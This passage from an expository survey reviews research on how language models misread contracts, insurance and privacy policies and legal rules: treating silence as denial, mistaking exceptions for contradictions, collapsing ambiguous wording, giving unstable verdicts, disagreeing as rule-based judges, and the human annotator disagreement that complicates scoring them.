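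Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026), in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, provide the best evidence on contracts that don't address a scenario. They wrote 58 scenarios, such as a death by suicide 13 months after a policy began, and asked three models how each of ten life insurance contracts would treat them. The models could answer "covered", "denied" or, if the contract had no clause governing the scenario, "not applicable". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 88% of its 580 verdicts, ChatGPT-5.3 on 73% and Gemini 3 on 65%.

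Together the models made 430 errors in 1,740 verdicts. The paper lists the five most common types, and the sixth follows from the totals:

| Right answer | Models' answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Denied | 207 |
| Not applicable | Covered | 126 |
| Covered | Denied | 30 |
| Covered | Not applicable | 30 |
| Denied | Covered | 23 |
| Denied | Not applicable | 14 |

In almost half of the errors, the models treated a document's silence as a denial. In one scenario, the owner of a policy wants to borrow against its cash value. One of the contracts has no clauses about loans, and all three models answered "denied", giving the missing clauses as their reason. They had evidently noticed the silence but drew a conclusion from it that differed from the benchmark's answer.

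It is debatable whether that conclusion was wrong. An owner who asks "can I borrow against this policy?" needs to hear "no" in either case, and the researchers combine "denied" and "not applicable" when they look at the contracts from the customer's side. If the two answers count as one, 221 of the errors disappear and the models' combined accuracy rises from 75% to 88%. The distinction matters more to someone comparing or redrafting contracts, who would need to remove a clause if the contract denies something but add one if the contract doesn't mention it.

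Most of the errors that remain after combining the answers are lenient. The models wrongly answered "covered" 149 times and wrongly withheld that answer 60 times. Anyone who knew only the headline finding about silence might have expected the opposite.

A contract's silence can also count in favour of a claim. Life insurance normally pays out whatever the cause of death, unless an exclusion applies. In another scenario, the insured person dies in a car accident while over the legal alcohol limit. Most of the contracts have no exclusion for alcohol, so the reference label is "covered", but many of the models' answers were "denied" or "not applicable". The label is open to question, though, because the beneficiary claims an *accidental* death benefit, an optional extra that these contracts don't include.

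The contracts were short and synthetic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote their first drafts, which may have helped it score well. The sensible response to the study is to define "not settled" in the prompt as "no clause addresses this point" and ask for it as a separate verdict.

### From one case to another

Models often apply a passage about one type of data, one customer or one year to a different one. GPT-5 did this with the Saudi policies when it took a retention period for website comments to cover all personal data. Models also sometimes treat statements about two different things as if they conflicted.

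*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) gives examples of both from a search for privacy policies that contradict themselves. Language models split 238 policies into short statements, and software paired each promise with the practices that might break it. A small entailment classifier scored the pairs. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) then voted on 956 of the pairs and confirmed 111 as contradictions.

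The classifier scored two statements by the game platform Roblox as almost certainly contradictory. One promised not to share video data, and the other said that Roblox shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. All three language models rejected the contradiction because the statements concern different data. All three also rejected 561 other pairs that the classifier had scored above 0.95 out of 1. No privacy expert checked their votes, but they were plainly right on examples like this one.

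The models were less reliable about products and groups of users. Duolingo's policy includes promises about Duolingo ABC, its reading app for children, and general statements about the company's practices. The models were told that statements about different products don't contradict each other, but they still confirmed some pairs of this kind as contradictions, apparently because the general statement had no explicit exception for the children's app. There is some basis for this, since a statement about all products does cover the children's app unless something in the policy limits it. It isn't known how many of the 111 confirmed pairs depend on this reasoning.

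Chen and colleagues measured the problem using claims paired with retrieved sentences that may concern different things. One claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the retrieved sentence described deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. A standard classifier called this a contradiction, but the right verdict is "not settled", regardless of which place the sentence describes.

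The paper's summary reports that over 80% of the contradictions found by such models are false. The detailed results show that this figure fits small classifiers trained for the task and not the one large language model in the test:

| | Classifier trained on five datasets | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| "Contradicted" verdicts that were wrong | 84% | 63% |
| "Supported" verdicts that were wrong | 74% | 43% |
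| Real contradictions missed | 8% | 41% |

Even Gemini's percentages make it seem less accurate than it was. Judging from the scores, the researchers left out 135 ambiguous pairs, and only 66 of the remaining 1,008 were real contradictions. Gemini wrongly reported a contradiction in about 67 of the other 942, or 7%, compared with about 35% for the classifier. When real contradictions are this rare, a modest error rate is enough to make most of the reported ones false. Real contradictions are also rare in retrieval, since most passages a search returns for a claim neither support nor contradict it.

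The researchers attribute the classifier's wrong "contradicted" verdicts to the annotators' habit of assuming that both texts describe the same situation. They removed training pairs whose texts shared few words, because they thought these pairs relied most on that assumption. The share of "contradicted" verdicts that were right rose only from 16% to 20%, so either the filter was too crude or the assumption explains just part of the problem.

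Newer models made a related mistake in the insurance study. One scenario concerned a loan on a joint policy, which insures two people, after the first had died. Only one of the ten contracts was a joint policy. Claude recognized this, but ChatGPT marked nearly all ten as covering the scenario, and Gemini marked most of them as denying it. ChatGPT and Gemini often cited descriptions as general as "whole life insurance" in support. There is less evidence that models mix up time periods, although relying on superseded passages was one of the common failures in Surge AI's 2026 test on professional documents.

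### Rules that seem to contradict their exceptions

Kaleida Health, a hospital group, says in its privacy policy that it gets written authorization before sharing health information with outside parties. Elsewhere, the policy lets it list patients in a directory without written authorization. All three of Brackin's models labeled this a contradiction.

The two statements conflict when read in isolation. A competent reader of the whole policy would more likely see a rule and its exception, which US health privacy law requires such notices to set out. Splitting the policy into separate statements makes this harder to see because it can remove the structure that presents one passage as an exception to the other.

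An accident in the study suggests that the models tend to read exceptions as contradictions. The final version of the software discarded pairs in which the practice looked like a standard exception, such as sharing with the user's consent or during a merger. An earlier version had already sent 30 of these pairs to the models, which confirmed eight as contradictions (27%), compared with 25 of the 263 ordinary pairs (10%). The sample is small, however, and the higher rate may arise simply because a rule and its exception are about the same subject, which could make them look more contradictory than two loosely related statements.

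Brackin argues that these pairs still matter because a customer who reads only the promise will be misled. That is a fair reason to include them in a study of misleading policies, but the same reasoning gives the wrong result when a model is checking a claim. The directory exception contradicts the claim "Kaleida never shares health information without written authorization", while the policy supports the claim "Kaleida generally needs written authorization to share health information". A model that decides the policy is inconsistent has no good basis for either verdict.

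The models could also be too reluctant to find contradictions. In a pilot with similar instructions, they dismissed 57 of the 71 pairs that the classifier had flagged, although a human reviewer considered 45 of the 71 genuine contradictions and seven clearly false. One recurring reason was that the models read the promise too narrowly.

### Wrong premises and wrong conclusions

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, suggest that errors like those above, which are easy to describe as bad final steps, usually start earlier. They gave models multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, each with the relevant legal rules, and asked them to reason step by step. Annotators then checked 120 chains of reasoning, 30 each from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, judging every intermediate step, or premise,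 separately from the conclusion.

Of the 537 premises, the annotators marked 115 as misinterpretations, eight as invented facts and eight as irrelevant. The published counts for the conclusions cover 118 of the 120 chains:

| | No flaw | False premises | Incomplete premises | Misquoted the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 59 | 11 | 0 |

On these figures, 84% of the wrong answers came from false premises and the rest from incomplete ones. No chain had correct, complete premises and a wrong conclusion, because the scheme doesn't allow for it. The researchers argue that when correct premises seem to lead to a wrong conclusion, the model must have left out a premise it needed.

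A missing premise can be found for any bad inference, so classifying errors as wrong conclusions from incomplete premises doesn't separate those a better search could fix from those it couldn't. If a model concludes from clause 9 of the messaging service's terms that messages never leave the company, the error does come from a missing premise, Schedule B, which a better search could supply. But a model that reads "may share" as "shares" has also left out a premise, that companies don't always do what they are allowed to do, and searching the document better wouldn't fix that error.

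A more useful way to classify the error is to check whether the document contains the missing premise. Schedule B is in the document, so a model that overlooks it has missed a cue. Contracts don't explain that being allowed to do something differs from doing it, because competent readers already know this, so a model that fails to apply the distinction has made an invalid inference.

This test settles many cases, but it can't be applied to the study's own counts. The "misinterpretation" category includes both leaving out part of the supplied text and misapplying a rule, so the 115 misinterpretations mix missed cues and invalid inferences in unknown proportions.

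One of the study's questions shows why it is hard, even by hand, to tell whether a model overlooked a passage or misapplied it. Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave afterwards. Her legal home is now Colorado if she intends to stay there "indefinitely", which the supplied text explains as having no definite plans to leave. Many models answered Montana because the course lasts only two years. They may have overlooked the explanation and used the everyday sense of the word, or they may have read it and misapplied it. Rerunning the question with the explanation next to Marla's plans would help to show which.

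The table also includes 13 right answers with flawed reasoning, out of 48. The pattern was stronger when an automated checker graded all 175 questions. GPT-4o chose the right answer 74% of the time, but only 45% of its responses combined a right answer with reasoning in which the checker found no flaw. These models are old and the checker was imperfect, but a model that reads "may" as "does" will still be right whenever the company does what it is permitted to do, so reviewing only wrong verdicts will miss those errors.

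## Why ambiguous legal and policy language makes the errors worse

Contracts, policies and statutes often contain wording that careful readers interpret differently, whereas in most of the examples so far, a careful reader could identify the right verdict. Such wording gives a model more ways to make a mistake and can make it hard to tell whether it made one.

### Five kinds of doubt in one clause

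Suppose a contract contains this clause:

> The supplier shall send biweekly reports on former customers and contractors, shall promptly correct any errors in them, and shall take appropriate steps to protect personal data.

The word "biweekly" is ambiguous because it can mean twice a week or every two weeks. The phrase "former customers and contractors" is ambiguous in its structure because "former" may describe only the customers or the contractors too. "Promptly" is vague because it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. An hour is prompt and a year isn't, but ten days may or may not be.

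"Appropriate steps" is vague too, but the drafters probably left it general on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for writing legislation in general terms. People who disagree can still vote for the same text, and a general rule can cover circumstances that nobody foresaw. A list of approved encryption methods, for example, would soon be out of date.

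Another law may define a term that looks like ordinary English, such as "personal data". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. That can include an IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet.

A competent reader uses the rest of the document to resolve these doubts where possible, and a model can fail at this in all three ways:

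| Wording | Overly literal reading | Missed cue | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "biweekly" | Rejects "reports are due every two weeks", although the contract sets a price for 26 reports a year | Overlooks the price and accepts "reports are due twice a week" | Accepts "reports are due twice a week" when nothing in the contract settles it |
| "former customers and contractors" | Rejects "the reports leave out current contractors", although the report template has the title "Past business partners" | Overlooks the template and accepts "the reports cover current contractors" | Accepts either claim when nothing in the contract settles it |
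| "promptly" | Rejects "the supplier may not wait a year to correct an error" because the clause gives no deadline | Overlooks a definition of "promptly" as five working days and rejects "the supplier must correct errors within two weeks" | Accepts "the supplier must correct errors within 24 hours" |
| "appropriate steps" | Rejects "the supplier may not post customers' bank details on a public website" because the clause doesn't mention websites | Overlooks an annex that requires encryption and rejects "the supplier must encrypt the data" | Accepts "the supplier must encrypt the data" because most companies do |
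| "personal data" | Rejects "the clause covers customers' home addresses" because it doesn't mention addresses | Overlooks a clause that adopts the GDPR's definitions and rejects "the clause covers IP addresses" | Accepts "the clause covers anonymous sales totals" |

When a separate law defines a term or a right, the passage needed to judge a claim may not be in the document. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineers' association, and asked whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase data under the GDPR. In the policy, IEEE promises to comply with the GDPR, but the exceptions to the right of erasure are in the GDPR itself. GPT-4o answered yes and explained how to send the request, without mentioning the exceptions. It was able to describe them, and did so when Dewri added "Provide a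 comprehensive answer" to the question.

Dewri also warns that a model may take "data controller" to mean the user, who in an everyday sense controls their own data. In the GDPR, the term means whoever decides how and why to process the data. Dewri gives these examples as illustrations and doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen. Knowledge of other laws can also mislead a model, as it did when GPT-5 read European rights into Saudi policies.

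### When the literal verdict is right

Lawyers have rules for choosing between readings, but different rules can support different readings. In the United States, textualists give most weight to a law's words, while purposivists give most weight to its purpose. There are also dozens of narrower rules, called canons. For example, under the omitted-case canon, a reader should not add anything the text leaves out. Under the absurdity doctrine, a court can set aside a reading that leads to a result no reasonable person could endorse.

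*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions a well-known puzzle about whether a park's ban on vehicles applies to ambulances. A reader who goes by the words would say yes, because an ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but a reader who thinks the ban exists to keep the park safe would probably say no.

A model that accepts the claim "the rule bans ambulances" or refuses to read an unlisted right into a privacy policy may be reading too literally, or it may be reading the text as a textualist judge would. A verdict is too literal only if a competent reader of that kind of document would have looked past the wording, and for some documents competent readers deliberately don't. The right reading also depends on the type of document. Courts often resolve doubts about an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, but they wouldn't do that with a tax statute.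 A prompt that asks only whether the document supports the claim leaves the model to choose which rule of interpretation to apply.

### Noticing a second reading

A model has to recognize that a text is ambiguous before it can choose between readings. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 short texts paired with claims. About 35% of the pairs had more than one right verdict. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but leaves it unsettled if each may be married to someone else. Some of the ambiguities came from sentence structure, as in "The novel has not been banned in many schools," which can mean either that many schools have not banned it or that few schools have.

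Nine crowd workers judged each ambiguous pair and had to choose a single verdict. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.12. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with a rewrite that had only one reading, kappa rose to 0.67. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the wording and not from careless or eccentric annotators. (The researchers had chosen these pairs for their ambiguity, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement ambiguity causes in general.)

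GPT-4 then had to write out the possible readings and give a verdict for each. Human judges accepted its full answer for 32% of 50 sampled pairs, compared with about 90% for the readings in the dataset. Some of the accepted answers from models still explained the ambiguity poorly. To separate two readings of a sentence, a model sometimes just added the claim to one version and its negation to the other, without identifying the ambiguous words.

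This score is for the early 2023 version of GPT-4, so it doesn't tell us how current models would perform. But the test measures whether a model notices both readings, which ordinary accuracy scores do not. A model can give a confident, well-argued verdict on one reading without noticing the other.

### The same dispute in nine phrasings

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US appeal about a contractor's insurance, the central question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". American judges often decide such questions by a term's ordinary meaning. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, reasoning that its answers should reflect how people use the word because it was trained on so much everyday text.

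*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that reasoning on 138 hypothetical disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, the policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. In an earlier study, 1,338 Americans had judged whether the insurance covered the losses, giving about 30 answers per dispute. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about the same disputes, using nine phrasings. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some added "not", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

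If a model applied one fixed interpretation to a dispute, it should give the same verdict every time. The verdict stayed the same in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

That makes the models look worse than they were. One phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the person was *not* covered, which confuses people as well. Four of the nine phrasings produced 67% of the answers that differed from a model's usual verdict on a dispute. Many of the models were also small, and some had no training in following instructions. Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 92% of the disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers hardly depended on the facts. GPT-4, the strongest model, reached the same verdict in at least eight of the nine phrasings for 68 of the 138 disputes.

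Even without the four worst phrasings, the models were consistent only about a third of the time. A party to a lawsuit could try several phrasings and show the court the one that gave the most favorable answer.

GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plain yes-or-no question, the probabilities it assigned to its answers explained 60% of the variation in how many people considered a loss covered (R² = 0.60). With the probability cut-off that best fit the human answers, GPT-4 would have matched the majority on 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

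In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a "sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought the sculptor was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favored "covered". The prompt included an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is an internal source, but paint isn't water. The instruction may have drawn the model's attention to "internal source" and caused it to overlook "water".

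Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues with GPT-5. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5's answers were fairly consistent across phrasings but still matched people's answers poorly. Newer models may therefore be largely free of the instability without being much better at judging ordinary meaning.

### Different answers to an identical question

Models can change their verdicts even when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 summarized the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognize the case. Each model then answered each question 20 times, with settings meant to remove randomness. A model counted as unstable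 on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unstable answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "more extensive than is necessary", and the models' answers to that varied between runs. None of the three kinds of error describes this well, because each answer was defensible and the mistake is presenting either one as settled.

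A more recent experiment had similar results for customer service. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Amazon's actual returns policy, which accepts many items only in "unused condition". It is unclear whether shoes worn once around the house would qualify. The researchers wrote 40 return requests that depended on ambiguities like this and paired each with ten customer personalities, making 400 scenarios. Four models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, acted as the service agent and talked to a simulated customer. Each conversation could end in one of seven ways, such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal.

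All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Two runs of the same model reached the same outcome more often, 28.6% to 69.5% of the time depending on the model. Partly because of this gap, Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that each model interprets the policy in its own way. But two answers are much more likely to match than four, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between models. The conversations also varied from run to run, and a different conversation can justify a different outcome.

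The policy itself seems to be part of the problem. Two people listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests without seeing any model's answers, and they disagreed substantially. When the researchers gave the agents a fixed rule for each ambiguity, the agents' score for how well they based their decisions on the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

### Unstable models that agree with each other

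Unstable models can disagree with each other at a different rate than people do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found this on the Thai bar exam, where three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers using the official grading rules and a reference answer.

The examiners largely agreed on two of the three exam questions. On the third question, some candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the code with the exception that decides the case. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion with good reasoning earns 7 or 8 points out of 10, and an answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1. The rules don't cover missing citations. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the other examiner gave them 1 or 2.

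If the models had split as the examiners did, about nine of the 26 would have sided with the strict examiner, but none did so consistently. For 22 models, the average score on the disputed answers was in or near the majority's range. Three models had averages between that range and the strict examiner's scores, and one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner with an average of 2.3.

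This evidence is thin, because the disputed scores come from three essays and the minority reading comes from one person. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out a problem that doesn't depend on the sample. Developers usually choose a model judge by how well it agrees with a panel of people, so when the panel splits, this method filters out judges that share the minority's reading.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found both instability and agreement in the models they tested. The models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but with the court on only 46% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. This may be partly because o1's summaries tilted some cases towards one side, which would have influenced all three models alike. Similar training could also have given the models similar leanings.

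Some simple arithmetic shows how models can be unstable and still agree. Suppose several models each find for the tenant in a dispute 90% of the time, at random. Two of them will agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of occasions. But the chance that one model gives the same answer 20 times in a row is only about 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, so it will usually count as unstable. The models share a leaning, and each of them sometimes departs from it.

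Changes in phrasing can shift which way a model leans. The 26 models in the Thai study all had the same instructions, and different instructions might have moved many of them towards the strict examiner. The number of possible answers also matters. The returns agents chose among seven outcomes, which gave them more ways to differ than a choice between two parties would.

Repeating or rewording a question can reveal that a model's answers are inconsistent, but asking more models does little to protect against a bias they share toward one interpretation. If 22 models interpret a grading rule the same way, their majority vote will not reveal the other interpretation.

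### The argument from ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the deeper problem is that a model settles the meaning at all. They call this "ambiguity collapse", and they use "ambiguity" to include vagueness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some terms have several legitimate readings even in context. (They set aside cases where one reading is clearly correct.)
2. Choosing among those readings involves values and purposes, so it isn't just a matter of looking up a fact. People normally make such choices by deliberating and giving reasons, and others can challenge the result.
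3. A model asked for a verdict tends to choose one reading without mentioning the others, because its training rewards confident answers and many applications accept only a label.
4. Users often treat the answer as final. The same choice may then apply to thousands of cases, with no identifiable person who has to defend it.
5. So the model's answer can hide a decision that an accountable person should have made openly.

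In the trampoline case, "landscaping" could mean changing the look of the land, looking after plants or altering the grounds more generally. A judge would compare these definitions and explain the choice in an opinion that other courts could criticize. ChatGPT simply answered that installing a trampoline could be part of landscaping. On this view, a perfectly consistent model would not solve the problem, because if every model gave the same answer, people might never learn that there had been a choice of definitions.

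One objection to leaving ambiguous wording unresolved is that people need a decision. A customer returning shoes under a policy that requires them to be "unused" needs a refund or a refusal, and judges and shop assistants settle such questions every day. Gur-Arieh and colleagues agree that models often have to pick one reading to be useful. They object only when doing so causes one of the harms they describe, such as hiding reasonable alternatives from the user.

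That concession makes the argument more plausible but narrower. For someone buying a cheap pair of shoes, a hidden choice does little harm, and a quick answer is more useful than a careful one. The argument is much stronger for the Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", because its yes-or-no answers determined which books students could read. The third and fourth premises are claims about how models and users behave. The paper supports them with examples and other researchers' work but doesn't measure how often the harms occur.

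In document checking, the model can usually give a verdict and name the reading behind it, for example "covered, if 'landscaping' includes installing equipment". A bare "not settled" would be less helpful, because the user couldn't tell whether the contract failed to address the question or allowed two readings, and those call for different action. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a system for moderating online content that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This uses the models' instability to detect ambiguity, but it will miss any case where the model chooses the same disputed reading every time.

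### Rules written for AI systems

AI developers face the same problems when they use models to grade replies against a written rulebook. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of a 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. The three models judged 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models to requests that forced a choice between two values.

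Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers checked disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the reply provided one. The judge o3 found no violation because the course contained nothing false, but Claude found one because leaving out established science conflicted with the rules on factual accuracy. In another case, o3 objected that an explanation of how banks assess loans lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude considered the explanation purely educational.

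Claude was the strictest judge overall, flagging 48% of the replies as violations or unclear cases, compared with 36% for o3 and 37% for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no judge was consistently strict or lenient, but this is true only of individual cases. The rates and the agreement figures imply that about 23% of all replies were flagged by Claude but not by o3, and about 10% by o3 but not by Claude. Making Claude more lenient would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but the judges would still interpret the rules differently.

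He and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity", and had models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges find that a reply complies, the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

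It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With 12 judges, a single dissenter gives 0.41.

In one experiment, five open models judged conversations against 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented on over 85% of them. This is unsurprising because most replies to everyday requests neither indicate such a desire nor conflict with it.

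#### Telling the judges how to interpret

The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and gave all the judges the same instruction for interpreting them. They tried 12 instructions, each on 5,000 conversations. One favored a narrow reading close to the text, another favored a broad reading based on purpose, and the other ten came from legal canons. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. Disagreement fell under many of the instructions for some rules, but under only a few for the rule about humanity's benefit.

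Allowing fewer interpretations can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue that in theory doing so can only reduce it. If ten of 12 interpretations lead to "complies" and two lead to "violates", the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only two interpretations for each verdict would raise it to 1. An instruction that narrows the interpretations helps when the remaining ones lead to the same verdict, and that has to be tested for each rule.

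Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. A broad reading of a ban is stricter, because it makes more replies count as violations. The models leaned towards the narrow reading on some rules, including one against toxicity and racism.

#### Redrafting the rules

The other remedy was to change the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once with each interpretive instruction. The researchers kept redrafts that reduced disagreement, and then measured the results on 5,000 new conversations:

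| Original rule: a reply must... | Redraft: a reply must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
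| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements. Before redrafting, the level of disagreement about threats to humanity was the same as if one of the 12 readings had differed from the other 11 on every conversation. After redrafting, it was the same as if one had differed on 8% of conversations.

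But the first three redrafts also require less, because each turns a duty to do something into a ban. Someone reading the original rule narrowly might say a pancake recipe breaks it by not opposing torture, but everyone can agree that the recipe satisfies the redraft, because it doesn't promote torture. Some of the increase in agreement probably comes from ordinary conversations like this. The change matters more when a user praises torture, because a neutral reply from the model would break the original rule but might satisfy the redraft. (The paper's discussion describes the change the other way round, but its list of rules shows duties becoming bans.) Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the chosen redrafts.

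All 12 readings in the redrafting experiment also came from one model following different instructions, so independently trained judges might still disagree about the new rules.

#### Agreement and correctness

Low entropy means that the judges agree, but they could still be wrong. For example, a rule that every reply satisfies would have an entropy of zero and be useless. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the judges follow the rule-maker's intent.

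Gur-Arieh et al. raise a more fundamental objection. They see a real moral disagreement when judges split over what benefits humanity, and they worry that redrafting the rule until the split disappears will only conceal that disagreement. He et al. accept that ambiguity is sometimes worth keeping, but they reply that courts have appeals and precedents to constrain general language, and that rules for AI systems have nothing comparable.

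Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about who should decide what a rule means. Disagreement among judges helps show where a rule needs a decision. If the drafters look at the disputed cases, decide what they want and then redraft, the new wording records their choice. Software that keeps whichever wording produces the least disagreement may change the rule without anyone choosing to.

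Someone checking another company's contract can't redraft it, but can tell the model how to read it. For example, the prompt could say to use the GDPR's definitions, give undefined words their ordinary meaning, and report both readings if the contract doesn't settle which is right. Writing these instructions involves making legal choices, so for an important contract the writer should know which rules of interpretation a court would apply.

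## When people disagree about the right verdict

Researchers count a model's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, so the count is reliable only if the labels are right. When a verdict and a label differ, the model may be wrong, but the annotators may also have made a mistake, or competent readers may disagree about the claim.

Two items from the ChaosNLI dataset illustrate the last two cases. In one, a woman wearing headphones sits on a bench, and the claim is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators accepted the claim, so it was labeled "supported". Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave the same item to 100 new people, and 93 of them answered "not settled". Judged against the original label, a model that agreed with those 93 would have seemed too strict.

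In the other item, a person glides along with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was again three to two for "supported", but the 100 new answers split evenly between "supported" and "not settled", so neither verdict is a fair label.

### Slips and real divisions

Nie and colleagues collected 100 answers for each of 3,113 items from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and they blocked workers who failed easy test questions. The new majority answer differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

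A small panel will often reach the opposite verdict from most readers. If 60% of all readers would accept a claim, a panel of five will vote to reject it about 32% of the time. For a panel of 100, the chance is about 2%.

A larger panel gives a more reliable majority, but it doesn't remove real disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 short text-and-claim pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form one cluster around the right answer. They did for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. One division was over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. The extra clusters also tended to improve predictions of held-back ratings, which random slips wouldn't do.

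In a smaller experiment, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.41 with single sentences to 0.56 with whole paragraphs. This is worrying for contracts, which are longer still, although fatigue from reading longer texts may explain some of the increase. The evidence that the ratings formed separate clusters was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences.

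In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MNLI items and write a reason for each label, to separate mistakes from real disagreements. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed. For 129 of the 878 labels (15%), none of the annotators who had given the label still accepted their own reason for it, so these labels look like mistakes. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so many of the disagreements remained.

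Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed this dataset and reported that annotators were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items. That figure is a ratio of odds, and "mislabel" here means departing from the consensus. In probabilities, their estimates come to about 35% for ambiguous items and 6% for the rest. Annotators were no more likely to reject their *own* labels later on ambiguous items, and if anything less likely. So a dissenting label on an ambiguous item is usually a considered opinion. (The researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which builds in some of the first result.)

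### What readers divide over

People, like models, differ in how strictly they judge claims. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examines claims that add a small detail to the text. Of 100 annotators, 97 accepted a claim that added "said the report", 32 accepted one that added "American", and only seven accepted one that added "all year round". An annotator who rejects the "American" claim is in the majority, but about a third of readers would find the objection too fussy.

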